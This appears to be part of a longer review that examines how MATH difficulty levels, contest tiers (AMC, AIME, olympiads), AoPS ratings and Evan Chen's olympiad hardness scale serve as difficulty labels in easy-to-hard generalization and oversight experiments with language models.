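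Some evidence supports using the levels as a common scale. Zhao, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction*, trained a small network to predict MATH levels from a model's internal state. They applied it to problems from six other sources, sending those with a high predicted level to a larger model and the rest to a smaller one. This worked better than choosing the model at random. However, the problems ranged from primary school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, so a predictor that recognized only very large differences in difficulty could have done well.

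As with MMLU's education levels, average accuracy can fall from one level to the next even if the difficulty of individual problems overlaps a great deal, especially between subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues found that accuracy varied substantially by subject as well as by level. GPT-2 averaged 8.8% in Precalculus and 8.3% in Prealgebra, even though people learn prealgebra years earlier.

Like other ordinal labels, the levels also have no fixed size. They can be compared by the odds of success, the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing. For GPT-2, the odds at Level 1 were about four times those at Level 5. For the model in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the ratio was about twelve. In the Alcumus example, the student's odds on the easiest problem of one topic were nearly 800 times those on the hardest. This last ratio should be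 larger because it compares two extreme problems rather than averages, but it suggests how much variation in difficulty five levels can hide.

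## Training on MATH Levels 1 to 3 and testing on Levels 4 and 5

Sun and colleagues used the MATH levels to imitate a situation in which people can supply solutions only to the easier problems. They trained models on solutions to problems from Levels 1 to 3, then tested them on all five levels. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 34.0% after reinforcement learning. One with 34 billion reached 52.5% by generating 1,024 solutions to each problem and choosing among them. Both percentages include Levels 1 to 3, and most of the smaller model's improvement was on those levels.

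### The dataset and the cut

Sun and colleagues chose MATH because its problems already had difficulty levels. They split it between Levels 3 and 4 to balance the two sides, with about 45% of the problems counted as easy and 55% as hard. They offer no evidence that people become unable to write correct solutions above Level 3.

The labels separated the questions well for their models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions at Levels 1 to 3 correctly answered 44.1% of the test questions at those levels and 14.9% of those at Levels 4 and 5. In the experiment by Hase and colleagues, the gap between high school and college questions was only about four points. The MATH results are therefore harder to dismiss on the grounds that the "easy" and "hard" questions were similar in difficulty.

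Sun and colleagues tested on the 500 problems in MATH-500, set aside another 500 for validation, and had 11,500 left for training. The published percentages imply that 238 of the test problems are at Levels 1 to 3 and 262 are at Levels 4 and 5.

### The solver and the reward model

The method uses a solver to write solutions and a reward model to score them. Both models started from Llemma, an open language model for mathematics.

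Sun and colleagues first trained the solver to imitate worked solutions to problems from Levels 1 to 3. They call these solutions "simulated human demonstrations" because other language models wrote them. They ran the experiment with two collections of solutions, one written by GPT-4 (PRM800K) and one by ChatGPT (MetaMath). The MetaMath training data also included solutions to GSM8K's arithmetic word problems, which are generally easier than MATH problems.

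The reward model also trained on Levels 1 to 3, where it learned to tell good solutions from bad ones. Sun and colleagues trained an outcome reward model to judge whether the final answer was right, a process reward model to judge whether each step was right, and a combined model on both kinds of labels. People labeled the steps in PRM800K, while the step labels for MetaMath came from Math-Shepherd, a dataset that estimates them automatically from final answers. On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong examples, the combined model judged 79.8% of steps and 74.4% of whole solutions correctly.

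At Levels 4 and 5, the reward model received a problem and the solver's attempt, but no human answer. The hope is that checking carries over to harder problems better than solving does. A student who can't solve an olympiad problem may still notice that someone else's solution divides by zero.

### Learning by imitation alone

Sun and colleagues first compared solvers trained to imitate solutions from all five levels with solvers trained only on those from Levels 1 to 3. The table shows the share of all MATH-500 questions that each answered correctly in a single attempt.

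| Solver | Source of solutions | Trained on all levels (%) | Trained on Levels 1–3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7b | PRM800K | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| Llemma 7b | MetaMath | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| Llemma 34b | PRM800K | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| Llemma 34b | MetaMath | 35.4 | 32.2 |

The largest gap is 3.2 points, or 16 questions. Sun and colleagues suggest that solvers learned some mathematics from MetaMath's better solutions but may have learned only the format of the task from PRM800K's. That would explain why the PRM800K solvers lost less than a point when trained without the hard problems.

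Sun and colleagues' breakdown for the 7b solver with MetaMath solutions shows that adding the hard problems (Levels 4 and 5) to the training data improved the score on the easy questions but not on the hard ones. They attribute this to the wider variety of problems. The solver trained on Levels 1 to 3 answered 39 of the 262 hard questions correctly, the one trained on all levels answered 36, and the one trained only on Levels 4 and 5 answered 40. These differences are small enough to be chance, but given these results, we can't assume that the 34b solver's 3.2-point gap comes from the hard questions.

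The breakdown is consistent with Hase and colleagues' main finding. But each of these solvers failed on about 85% of the hard questions, so they had learned little of what those questions require from either easy or hard training data. The SGR would add little here. Sun and colleagues decided against such a measure because models trained only on easier problems sometimes outperformed models trained on all the problems.

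### Choosing among many solutions

In re-ranking, the solver stays as it is and writes many solutions to each problem. The simplest way to use them is majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. Weighted voting gives each solution a weight equal to its score from the reward model. If the reward model estimates the probabilities that the steps of a solution are correct as p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ, the weight is their product:

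weight = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

One very doubtful step is enough to bring the weight close to zero.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which the task is to find the length of a hallway. A robot goes down it in 90 seconds and takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. Of the solver's attempts, 139 gave 36 metres, the result of dividing 90 by 2.5 without converting the units, and only 99 gave the correct answer, 10 metres. Majority voting would have chosen 36. Weighted voting chose 10, because the weights of the solutions that gave 10 added up to 23.7, compared with 11.3 for those that gave 36. MATH labels this problem Level 5, although it requires little more than converting units.

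Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting did better than majority voting overall, and their charts show a larger advantage on the harder levels. They conclude that reward models generalize from easy to hard problems better than solvers do. The reward model helped most in Algebra, Intermediate Algebra and Precalculus, and least in Counting and Probability.

Most of the rise to 52.5% came from voting, which needs no reward model. The 34b solver trained on easy PRM800K solutions, which appears to have produced this result, scored 24.8% with one attempt and 46.0% with a majority vote among 256. The reward model and the additional attempts together account for the last 6.5 points. Solving every question on Levels 1 to 3 and none on Levels 4 and 5 would give only 47.6%, so the system must have solved some Level 4 and 5 questions, probably many more than the minimum needed to reach 52.5%.

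The advantage is larger on hard questions partly because they also leave more room for improvement. On an easy problem, the most common answer is usually right already, so the reward model has nothing to correct. A reward model could be worse at judging hard solutions than easy ones and still change more hard answers from wrong to right. Measuring how much it loses by training only on easy problems would require a comparison with a reward model trained on all levels, but the re-ranking charts include only reward models trained on Levels 1 to 3.

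### Reinforcement learning, level by level

Re-ranking takes a lot of computation, since the solver has to write hundreds of solutions to every question. Reinforcement learning is meant to improve the solver itself. The solver writes solutions to training problems, each solution gets a reward, and training makes solutions like the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward can depend on the known final answer for problems from Levels 1 to 3, but it comes from the reward model alone for Levels 4 and 5.

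Sun and colleagues tried several algorithms for training the solver. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) keeps generating new solutions as the solver changes. Iterative direct preference optimization (DPO) learns in rounds from pairs of better and worse solutions. The table gives the main results for the 7b solver whose training began with MetaMath solutions, with one attempt at each question. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

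| Training of the 7b solver | Levels 1–3 (%) | Levels 4–5 (%) | All (%) | Hard questions solved, of 262 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, Levels 1–3 | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 | 39 |
| PPO on Levels 1–3, known answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 | 40 |
| DPO on Levels 1–3, known answers and reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 | 42 |
| PPO on all levels, reward model, known answers for Levels 1–3 only | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 | 42 |
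| DPO on all levels, reward model, known answers for Levels 1–3 only | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 | 28 |
| PPO on all levels, known answers for all, no reward model | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 | 35 |

(The solver trained by imitation scores 28.8% here and 30.0% in the earlier comparison. Sun and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

The best solvers correctly answered 26 more questions than the solver they started from, 23 of them at Levels 1 to 3. The other three raised the score on the 262 questions at Levels 4 and 5 by 1.1 percentage points. A score of 15% on that many questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could easily produce a gain of that size.

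A smaller gain on hard questions is expected, but the difference is large even if we compare odds instead of percentages. The odds of solving an easy question rose by 47%, and the odds of solving a hard one rose by 9%. The pattern was similar with PRM800K solutions: the best solver went from solving 67 easy questions to 108, and from 32 hard ones to 39.

Training on the hard problems doesn't seem to have mattered much either. DPO trained on Levels 1 to 3 alone matched PPO trained on all five levels. When DPO also used the harder problems, with the reward model in place of known answers, it solved 28 hard questions, down from 42. The PRM800K results are slightly more favourable to training on the hard problems. PPO solved 37 hard questions after training on Levels 1 to 3 with known answers, and 39 after training on all levels with the reward model.

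Sun and colleagues instead emphasize that their best solver scored 34.0%, while the previous best model trained with reinforcement learning, which had used solutions from all levels, scored 33.0%. The margin is five questions out of 500, and they don't break down the older model's score by level. Still, the comparison shows that a model can reach a similar overall score without human solutions at Levels 4 and 5.

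The solvers trained with known answers to the hard problems did worse than the best solvers trained without them, although they should have set a ceiling. PPO with all the answers solved 35 hard questions, while the best solver without them solved 42. With PRM800K solutions, the figures were 28 and 39, and PPO on Levels 4 and 5 alone solved only 24. A likely reason is that solvers seldom earn a reward on hard problems because they rarely get them right. Without a meaningful ceiling, these results can't be used to calculate what share of the benefit of hard supervision the easy supervision provided.

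The experiment also appears to have used answers to hard problems indirectly. Sun and colleagues decided when to stop each reinforcement learning run by checking accuracy on validation problems from all five levels. Choosing a stopping point this way gives the model far less information than training on the answers would, but a supervisor without answers at Levels 4 and 5 couldn't do it.

The findings on re-ranking and reinforcement learning are compatible. Re-ranking needs only one or a few correct solutions among hundreds of attempts, and a reward model that scores them above the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning raises test scores only if the solver learns to get problems right on its first attempt. A reward model that misjudges a quarter of solutions may be accurate enough to change the result of a vote among hundreds of attempts and still give the solver a poor training signal.

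Re-ranking is therefore the stronger evidence that something learned at Levels 1 to 3 carries over to Levels 4 and 5, though it is evidence about checking solutions. In the reinforcement learning results, the solver mostly improved at the levels for which it had answers, which is little evidence that it learned to solve harder problems.

### Programming problems in three tiers

Sun and colleagues repeated the re-ranking experiment with APPS, a set of programming problems divided into three tiers (introductory, interview and competition). They trained the solvers and an outcome reward model on introductory problems only. The solvers were Code Llama models with 7 and 34 billion parameters. The table shows how many of a sample of 500 test problems the larger model solved. A problem counts as solved if the model's program passed every test.

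| Tier | Problems | One attempt | Best of 16, chosen by the reward model | At least one correct among 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 100 | 21 | 30 | 44 |
| Interview | 300 | 18 | 32 | 55 |
| Competition | 100 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The number of interview problems solved rose from 18 to 32, although neither the solver nor the reward model had trained on that tier. A solver trained on all three tiers solved only 15 in one attempt. The smaller model improved from 9 to 15.

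At the competition tier, the larger model went from solving one problem to solving three, and the smaller one went from none to three. These numbers are too small to show or rule out generalization to competition problems.

The last column of the table shows how often the reward model chose a correct program when at least one of the 16 was correct. For the larger model, it did so on 68% of the introductory problems, 58% of the interview problems and three of the eight competition problems. For the smaller model, the share was about half at every tier. So there is slight evidence, from one of the two models, that the reward model became less reliable as the problems got harder.

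### The levels in later training studies

Researchers have since used the MATH levels to decide which problems a model trains on and in what order. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) trained models on Levels 1 to 4, which they call "trivial", "easy", "medium" and "hard", and held out Level 5 to test generalization. Their method, E2H Reasoner, starts mostly with problems from the lower levels and gradually shifts towards the higher ones. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they had correct answers for all their training problems.

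They also trained some models on only Level 4 and others on only Level 5. The table shows accuracy on Level 5 for three small models. The gradual schedule is the simpler of their two schedules.

| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5 3B (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| Levels 1–4, evenly mixed | 25.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 |
| Levels 1–4, gradual | 28.6 | 38.1 | 15.8 |
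| Level 4 only | 20.6 | 36.0 | 0.3 |
| Level 5 only | 3.7 | 36.8 | 7.6 |

For the larger Qwen model, mixed training on Levels 1 to 4 worked exactly as well as training on Level 5, so the SGR is 100%. For the smaller Qwen model, the SGR is meaningless because training on Level 5 made the model worse. For Llama, mixed training lowered the score by 3.4 points and Level 5 training lowered it by 6.0, and dividing the first loss by the second gives an SGR of 57%.

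Parashar and colleagues conclude that small models largely can't learn to reason directly from difficult examples. That fits the results for the smaller Qwen model and Llama, but the larger Qwen model learned from Level 5 as well as from the evenly mixed levels. The training algorithm helps explain the difference. It has the model try each problem eight times and reinforces the attempts that score better than the rest. If all eight answers are wrong, the algorithm has no correct one to reinforce. With an 8.2% chance of success on each attempt, this happens about half the time (0.918⁸ = 0.50). At Level 1, where the untrained smaller model scored 40.1%, it happens about 2% of the time.

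Parashar and colleagues' gains on Level 5 look much larger than those of Sun and colleagues, but some of them probably have little to do with mathematics. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that the same Qwen model with 3 billion parameters solved 62.2% of MATH problems without further training. Averaged over the levels in their usual proportions, Parashar and colleagues' figures come to about 40% before training and 61% after, so the model's score after their training was about the same as the other group measured without it. Their lower starting score may reflect the prompt or the way they extracted answers, and training on problems of any level could correct for either.

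Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on MATH's training problems raised this model's score only to 64.6%, and that training on the test problems gave the same score. If even training on the test problems adds only two or three points, an easy-to-hard experiment on this model has almost no gap between its floor and ceiling scores.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups the levels differently. It tests which training data suits a model that has had no instruction training, using three sets of about 8,000 problems each. The easy set combines GSM8K with MATH Level 1, the medium set covers Levels 1 to 4, and the hard set covers Levels 3 to 5. The medium and hard sets overlap at Levels 3 and 4, and the hard set includes Level 3, which Sun and colleagues count as easy.

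Mistral 7B did worse the harder its training data was, and on the hard set its solutions grew longer without becoming more accurate. But Qwen2.5 7B did best on the hard set and worst on the easy one. Before training, Mistral had solved 4.2% of MATH-500 and Qwen 64.6%, so Zeng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the data has to match the model's ability. Their scores are averages over six mathematics tests, so they don't measure how well training on low levels transfers to high ones.

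Studies from 2026 continue to vary the difficulty of training data, though with other measures of it:

- *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simpler tasks and tested them on more complex ones. Every method except plain imitation improved results on the complex tasks, which the paper describes as in line with Sun and colleagues.
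- *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used reinforcement learning on medium and hard subsets of MATH. Averaged over five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 36.1% to 44.7% with a medium subset and to 42.0% with a hard one. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the two subsets were almost equal.
- *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) had a stronger model guide a weaker one's training. Problems from GSM8K alone, or from the most difficult part of a harder collection, generally gave worse results than a broad mixture.

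Together, these studies make it doubtful that a level has a fixed value as training data, although none of them directly repeats Sun and colleagues' experiment. Training on Level 5 was useless for one Qwen model, but for another twice its size it was as good as training on Levels 1 to 4.

### Moving the cut

No one seems to have published a version of Sun and colleagues' experiment that splits easy from hard problems after Level 2 or after Level 4. Moving the split would also change the amount of training data. About 27% of the problems would count as easy if the split came after Level 2, and about 73% if it came after Level 4. A fair comparison would train on the same number of problems each time and always test on Level 5.

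Parashar and colleagues come closest to varying the range of training levels, but they removed levels starting with the easiest. With the amount of training held constant, the smaller Qwen model scored 20.6% on Level 5 after training on Level 4, 21.0% after Levels 3 and 4, 21.5% after Levels 2 to 4, and 25.7% after Levels 1 to 4. Adding Level 1 raised the score most, although its problems are the furthest in difficulty from the test. This suggests that low levels can help a weak model start learning, but it doesn't show how the model would score without Levels 3 and 4.

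Chen and colleagues divided MATH into five difficulty groups and trained a model on each. These groups may not match MATH's original levels. Models trained on harder groups did well on easier ones, but models trained on easier groups struggled with harder ones. On each group, they also compared the model trained on it with the average of the other four, and this gap widened as the groups got harder. Part of the gap is probably memorization, because they tested each model on the problems used for training, including its own.

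Kordi and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that the distance between training and test difficulty matters. They grouped questions into ten bins by how difficult they were for models, and found that training helped less the further the test bin was from the training bin, in either direction. This suggests that a model trained on Levels 1 and 2 should do worse on Level 5 than one trained on Levels 1 to 4. It is hard to predict how much worse, because nobody knows how far apart the levels are.

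Moving the cut between easy and hard questions can change a reported result even when the models stay the same. By the usual proportions, about two fifths of the questions at Levels 1 to 3 are at Level 3. If the 23 additional easy questions that Sun and colleagues' best solver answered were spread evenly, about nine of them would be at Level 3. Counting Level 3 as hard would then make the gain on hard questions 12 out of about 357, or 3.4 points, about three times the reported 1.1. This would not be a fair test, since the solver had learned from Level 3 solutions.

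## AMC, AIME and the olympiads: contest tiers as a ladder

Many of the problems in MATH come from mathematics contests, and researchers often use the contest as the difficulty label. The American contests suit this use because each one selects students for the next. Students who do well in the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) can enter the AIME, the best AIME entrants go on to a national olympiad, and a few of those reach the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A competition tier, meaning one stage in this sequence, describes a whole contest, much as an education level in MMLU describes a whole subject. The contests also differ in ways other than the difficulty of their problems.

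### The rungs

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs all of these contests except the IMO. According to the MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions*, more than 300,000 students take the AMC. The table shows the current rules.

| Contest | Problems | Time | Minutes per problem | Answer | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 8 | 25 | 40 minutes | 1.6 | One of five options | Grade 8 or below, under 15.5 years |
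| AMC 10 | 25 | 75 minutes | 3 | One of five options | Grade 10 or below, under 17.5 years |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 75 minutes | 3 | One of five options | Grade 12 or below, under 19.5 years |
| AIME | 15 | 3 hours | 12 | A whole number from 0 to 999 | By invitation, mainly from the AMC 10 and 12 |
| USAJMO and USAMO | 6 | 9 hours over two days | 90 | Written proof | By invitation, mainly from AMC and AIME scores |
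| IMO | 6 | 9 hours over two days | 90 | Written proof | National teams |

The selection process starts with the AMC 10 and AMC 12, and the AMC 8 is not part of it. The AMC 10 leaves out trigonometry and the more advanced parts of algebra and geometry, while the AMC 12 covers the whole high school curriculum except calculus. MAA invites at least the top 2.5% of AMC 10 entrants and the top 5% of AMC 12 entrants to the AIME. It then adds each student's AMC score to 20 times their AIME score. (Another MAA page still gives the multiplier as 10.) Students with the best totals from the AMC 12 qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and those with the best totals from the AMC 10 qualify for its junior version, the USAJMO.

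The two olympiads together take about 500 students. In 2026 that was roughly the top 11% of AIME participants, according to MAA's *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026). About 60 students then attend a summer programme, where they start a series of tests used to select the six-member American IMO team.

The AIME admits only students who excelled in an earlier contest. For research on oversight, this selection is an advantage over school grades, because it is evidence that most people could not work out the correct answers themselves. MAA's *Analysis of 2010 AIME Results* covers 6,528 students, who solved 4.9 of the 15 problems on average. Only 121 of them (1.9%) solved the last one.

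### What else changes from rung to rung

Different contests have different entrants as well as different problems, so their success rates are not comparable. In 2010, 67% of AIME entrants solved problem 2, while MAA's figures for that year's AMC 8 show that 23% of 153,211 students solved problem 8. The AIME problem was almost certainly harder, but the students who tried it were much better at mathematics.

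Questions that appear in two contests show the effect more directly. Problem 17 of the 2011 AMC 10A was also problem 8 of that year's AMC 12A. (Each contest has an A and a B version, held on different dates.) It gives a sequence of eight numbers, A to H, in which C is 5 and any three consecutive terms add up to 30, and asks for A + H. The sequence repeats every three terms, so H equals B, and A + B is 30 − 5, or 25. MAA's *Analysis of the 2011 AMC 10 A Results* and the tables published with it show that 66% of AMC 10 entrants and 80% of AMC 12 entrants answered correctly.

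In the 2011 AMC 10, the youngest entrants scored highest on average. Students in eighth grade or below averaged 81.3 points, compared with 62.4 for ninth graders and 70.5 for tenth graders, according to the MAA. Presumably, few eighth graders enter a contest for students up to two years older unless they are exceptionally good at math.

The time per problem also rises, from about a minute and a half in the AMC 8 to an hour and a half in the olympiads. Some AMC problems are hard mainly because students have at most about three minutes for each. That difficulty matters little for a language model, which usually has no time limit.

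The answer format affects how much a correct answer proves. On the last problem of the 2011 AMC 10A, 83% of students left the answer blank, which earns some credit, while a wrong answer earns none. Only 4% of all students answered correctly, or 24% of those who gave an answer. Random guessing would get 20%, so the 4% is almost no evidence that anyone solved the problem. Guessing is nearly useless on the AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, but a student who spots a pattern and can't explain it still gets full credit, while an olympiad requires the explanation.

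A model could do worse on the USAMO than on the AIME because the problems are harder or because it is bad at writing proofs. We can't tell which from the contest names alone.

### The order within a paper

Problems usually get harder from the start of a paper to the end, so a problem's number is a finer difficulty label than its contest. As a check on this label, the last column of the table gives the rank correlation between a problem's number and the share of students who did not solve it, calculated from MAA's percentages.

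| Paper | Easiest problem | Hardest problem | A pair out of order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 8, 2010 | 1 (94% correct) | 24 (17%) | 8 (23%) and 21 (35%) | 0.75 |
| AMC 10A, 2011 | 2 (87%) | 24 (3%) | 6 (31%) and 17 (66%) | 0.83 |
| AIME, 2010 | 2 (67%) | 15 (2%) | 7 (21%) and 14 (23%) | 0.87 |

Problem order is informative about difficulty in all three papers, but some problems are badly out of place. The sequence question was number 17 on its AMC 10 paper but the fourth easiest. In the 2010 AIME, fewer students solved problem 1 than any of problems 2 to 6.

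The correlations probably overstate slightly how well problem order tracks difficulty. Students who run out of time leave the last problems blank, so a late problem gets a low percentage of correct answers partly because it comes late. Contest results can't separate the effect of position from that of difficulty, but an experiment that gave students the problems in random order would.

### The AoPS ratings and the overlap between rungs

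The contests overlap enough in difficulty that some late AMC problems are harder than early AIME problems. The best-known attempt to put them all on one scale is AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings*, which rates groups of problems from 1 (easiest) to 10 (hardest). The table shows its ratings for five contests by problem number, taken from a November 2025 copy of the page.

| Rating | AMC 10 | AMC 12 | AIME | USAMO and IMO |
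|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11–15 | 5–10 | Easiest of 1–3 | |
| 2.5 | 16–20 | 11–15 | Usual 1–3 | |
| 3 | 21–25 | 15–20 | Hardest of 1–3, usual 4–6 | |
| 4 | | 21–25 | Hardest of 4–6, usual 7–10 | |
| 5 | | | 11–13 | |
| 6 | | | 14–15 | Easier 1 and 4 |
| 7 | | | | Extremely hard 1 and 4, easy to medium 2 and 5 |
| 8 | | | | Medium to hard 2 and 5, easiest 3 and 6 |
| 9 | | | | Average 3 and 6 |

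The last five problems of an AMC 10 are rated the same as AIME problems 4 to 6 and higher than a usual AIME problem 1. A few AMC problems are rated much higher. The wiki's example of a problem rated 5.5 is the last problem of the 2011 AMC 12A, which about 3% of entrants answered correctly. An experiment that trains a model on the AMC and tests it on the AIME would therefore have some training problems harder than some test problems.

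According to the wiki, these ratings are approximate estimates, and experienced readers are welcome to improve them. The levels refer to averages, so a single problem may be easier or harder than its level suggests. The ratings generally take the available time into account, but many are "not directly comparable" because contests have different rules.

AoPS Wiki rates multiple-choice problems as though students had to find the answer without options. Students taking the AMC can use the options as hints, so they get more AMC problems right than AIME problems with the same rating. The ratings therefore suit language model tests in which the options are removed, but a researcher can't check them just by comparing the percentages of correct answers in the two contests.

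Within a single paper, such a check is possible. Grouping the 2010 AIME problems by the ratings in the table gives these averages:

| AIME problems | Usual rating | Average share of students who solved them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 2.5 | 56 |
| 4–6 | 3 | 52 |
| 7–10 | 4 | 25 |
| 11–13 | 5 | 14 |
| 14–15 | 6 | 12 |

The averages fall in the expected order, which supports using the ratings to rank groups of problems by difficulty. But the steps are very uneven: the success rate halved between ratings 3 and 4 and barely changed between 5 and 6. The last group also combines problem 14, which 23% of students solved, with problem 15, which 2% solved. One paper can't establish the size of the steps, but these results are a reason not to treat the ratings as an interval scale.

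The ratings are also inconsistent in places. AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings* page puts AIME problem 13 at 5 on its general scale but at 6 in its list of contests. The general scale puts AIME problem 10 at 5 in a September 2025 copy of the page and at 4 in the November copy. A study that uses these ratings should therefore give the date of the version it used.

Problems shared between the AMC 10 and AMC 12 can also be rated inconsistently. According to the wiki, the two contests have shared about half their questions since around 2020, and these appear up to three places later in the AMC 10. Areteem's *2025 AMC 10A & AMC 12A Answer Key Released* (2025) lists ten shared questions in the 2025 papers, of which six appeared more than three places later, including two that appeared eight places later. The rating table accommodates most of these shifts because it allows for difficulty rising faster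 in the AMC 12. But one question was number 24 in the AMC 10A and number 23 in the AMC 12A, so its rating is 3 or 4 depending on which paper a researcher copied it from.

### Turning percentages into a scale

Ding and colleagues used student results to rate problems individually. Their contest dataset has 3,975 problems from the AMC, the AIME and HMMT, a tournament that students at Harvard and MIT organize. They started with the percentage of students who solved each problem and applied item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of problems and the ability of solvers together. Their formula for the chance that a student solves a problem is the one that AoPS uses for Alcumus, with an allowance for guessing:

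P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. With five options, c is 0.2, so a student whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has a 60% chance of answering correctly, compared with 50% if guessing were impossible.

The difficulty scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, look sensible. An AMC 10 problem that scores 0.13 asks how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes if one takes 20 seconds per cupcake and the other 30. Together they frost five a minute, so the answer is 25. An AMC 12 problem about the area of the polygon whose corners are the points where two curves cross scores 0.26. A problem about remainders of square numbers from HMMT's November contest scores 0.59, and one from its February contest scores 0.78.

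How much better one contest's entrants are than another's can't be judged from percentages alone. The AMC 10 and AMC 12 share some questions, which helps in comparing their entrants. On the sequence question, the AMC 12 entrants' odds of success were about twice those of the AMC 10 entrants. If we ignore guessing and treat each group as one typical student, the formula puts the AMC 12 group about 0.7 higher in ability. The AMC and AIME share no questions, so placing them on one scale requires other information or an assumption about how far apart the two groups are.

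Ding and colleagues saw no need to verify these difficulties with a survey, because the difficulties come from real contest results. They report that their estimates agree well with the AoPS ratings, but the estimates may not be independent of those ratings. They also describe cross-checking the estimates against human ratings from their data sources, and their published data include lower and upper ratings that look like AoPS values. If the AoPS ratings helped to place the contests on the scale, the estimates would agree with them even if both were wrong about the distance between contests.

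The models also faced a different task from the students. Ding and colleagues removed the answer options and dropped the questions that make no sense without them. The formula accounts for random guesses, but not for students who test each option or rule some out. So a problem that was easy for students because of its options may be harder for a model than its difficulty score implies.

They also ran an easy-to-hard experiment. They used these scores to divide the contest problems into seven bins, fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on each, and compared the results with training on a random mixture. Training helped most when the test problems were about as difficult as the training problems. Models trained on the harder bins generalized much worse than the one trained on the mixture. These results are less encouraging than Hase and colleagues' for science questions, and closer to what Kordi and colleagues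 found with their ten bins.

The ratings from LIVE by Po-Shen Loh connect the contests more simply, because the same users can try problems from every AMC and AIME paper on the site.

### Evan Chen's ratings of olympiad problems

The AoPS ratings get coarser towards the top, where the easiest and hardest problems of an olympiad are only a few steps apart. Evan Chen, a coach of the American IMO team, rates each problem separately. *mohs hardness scale* (Chen, 2019) presented his ratings as a reference for students choosing practice problems. *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) describes the current version, which runs from 0 to 60 in steps of 5, although few problems get more than 50.

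A problem rated 5 is just hard enough for the IMO. A rating of 25 is typical of problem 2 or 5, and is the lowest at which members of the strongest teams might struggle. Usually only a handful of students solve a problem rated 45, and a problem rated 50 is among the hardest ever set at the IMO.

Olympiads set three problems on each of two days, and each set is supposed to get harder. Chen's ratings of the 25 IMO papers from 2000 to 2024 follow this order only loosely. They range from 5 to 20 for the first problem, 5 to 45 for the second, and 25 to 45 for the third. In 2011, the second problem was rated above the third. "IMO problem 2" is therefore a poor difficulty label, because its ratings cover almost the whole scale.

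Chen considers students' scores but doesn't base his ratings on them alone. He rates problems 2 and 3 of the 2017 IMO both at 40, although their average scores were 2.304 and 0.042 out of 7. He thinks the marking scheme for problem 2 was too generous, and that the problem took so long that students had little time for problem 3. He has since given problem 3 to students on its own, and many solved it. In other cases the scores changed his mind. He solved the first problem of the 2005 IMO immediately, but rated it 20 after finding that top countries had students who failed on it.

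This judgement can correct for a bad marking scheme or a lack of time, which percentages can't. But Chen calls the ratings "ultimately my personal opinion", and there is no second rater to show how much experts would disagree. Some of his own students think problem 3 of 2017 should be a 35.

Chen's ratings also assume a well-trained student. A problem that is routine for anyone who knows projective geometry gets a 15, because many olympiad students have to study that subject separately. A language model has probably read about projective geometry and most other olympiad techniques, so the part of a rating that reflects uncommon knowledge may overstate the problem's difficulty for a model.

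### Epoch AI's combined scale

Epoch AI combined the AoPS ratings with Chen's in its analysis of the 2025 contests to track models' results from the AIME to the IMO. It took most of the scores from MathArena, which tests models on recent contests. The table shows how Epoch sorted the problems and what it found.

| Combined rating | Problems | Results on 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AIME 1–3 | Several models above 95% |
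| 3 | AIME 4–6 | Several models above 95% |
| 4 | AIME 7–10 | Several models above 95% |
| 5 | AIME 11–13 | Several models above 95% |
| 6 | AIME 14–15 | GPT-5 best, with 69% |
| 7 | USAMO and IMO, rated 5–15 by Chen | All five problems tested by MathArena solved at least once |
| 8 | USAMO and IMO, rated 20–35 by Chen | Solutions to all four problems, mostly by unreleased models |
| 9 | USAMO and IMO, rated 40–50 by Chen | No solutions to either problem |

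The 69% is 11 correct answers out of 16, from four attempts at each of four problems. One more correct answer would have raised it to 75%. GPT-5 solved each problem at least once, so Epoch concludes that it was able to solve them but not reliably. To enlarge the sample, Epoch added 15 HMMT problems with AoPS ratings between 5.5 and 6, and GPT-5 scored 78% on those.

There is much less evidence at the top. The 2025 IMO had three problems rated 7, two rated 8 and one rated 9. Experimental models from several companies, including a version of Google's Deep Think, solved all but the one rated 9, which was enough for a gold medal. Epoch also tried the public version of Deep Think ten times on each of two problems from the 2024 IMO, one rated 8 and one rated 9, and it failed every time.

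Epoch suggests that models have nearly saturated rating 8 but not rating 9. The failure on the 2024 problem rated 8 makes the claim about rating 8 fragile, although the public model was weaker than the one that won gold. The score of zero on rating 9 comes from only three problems, and a model able to solve half of all such problems would still fail all three one time in eight. Epoch acknowledges that it has to assume these three are not very unusual. The results also date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the results don't show the limits of current models.

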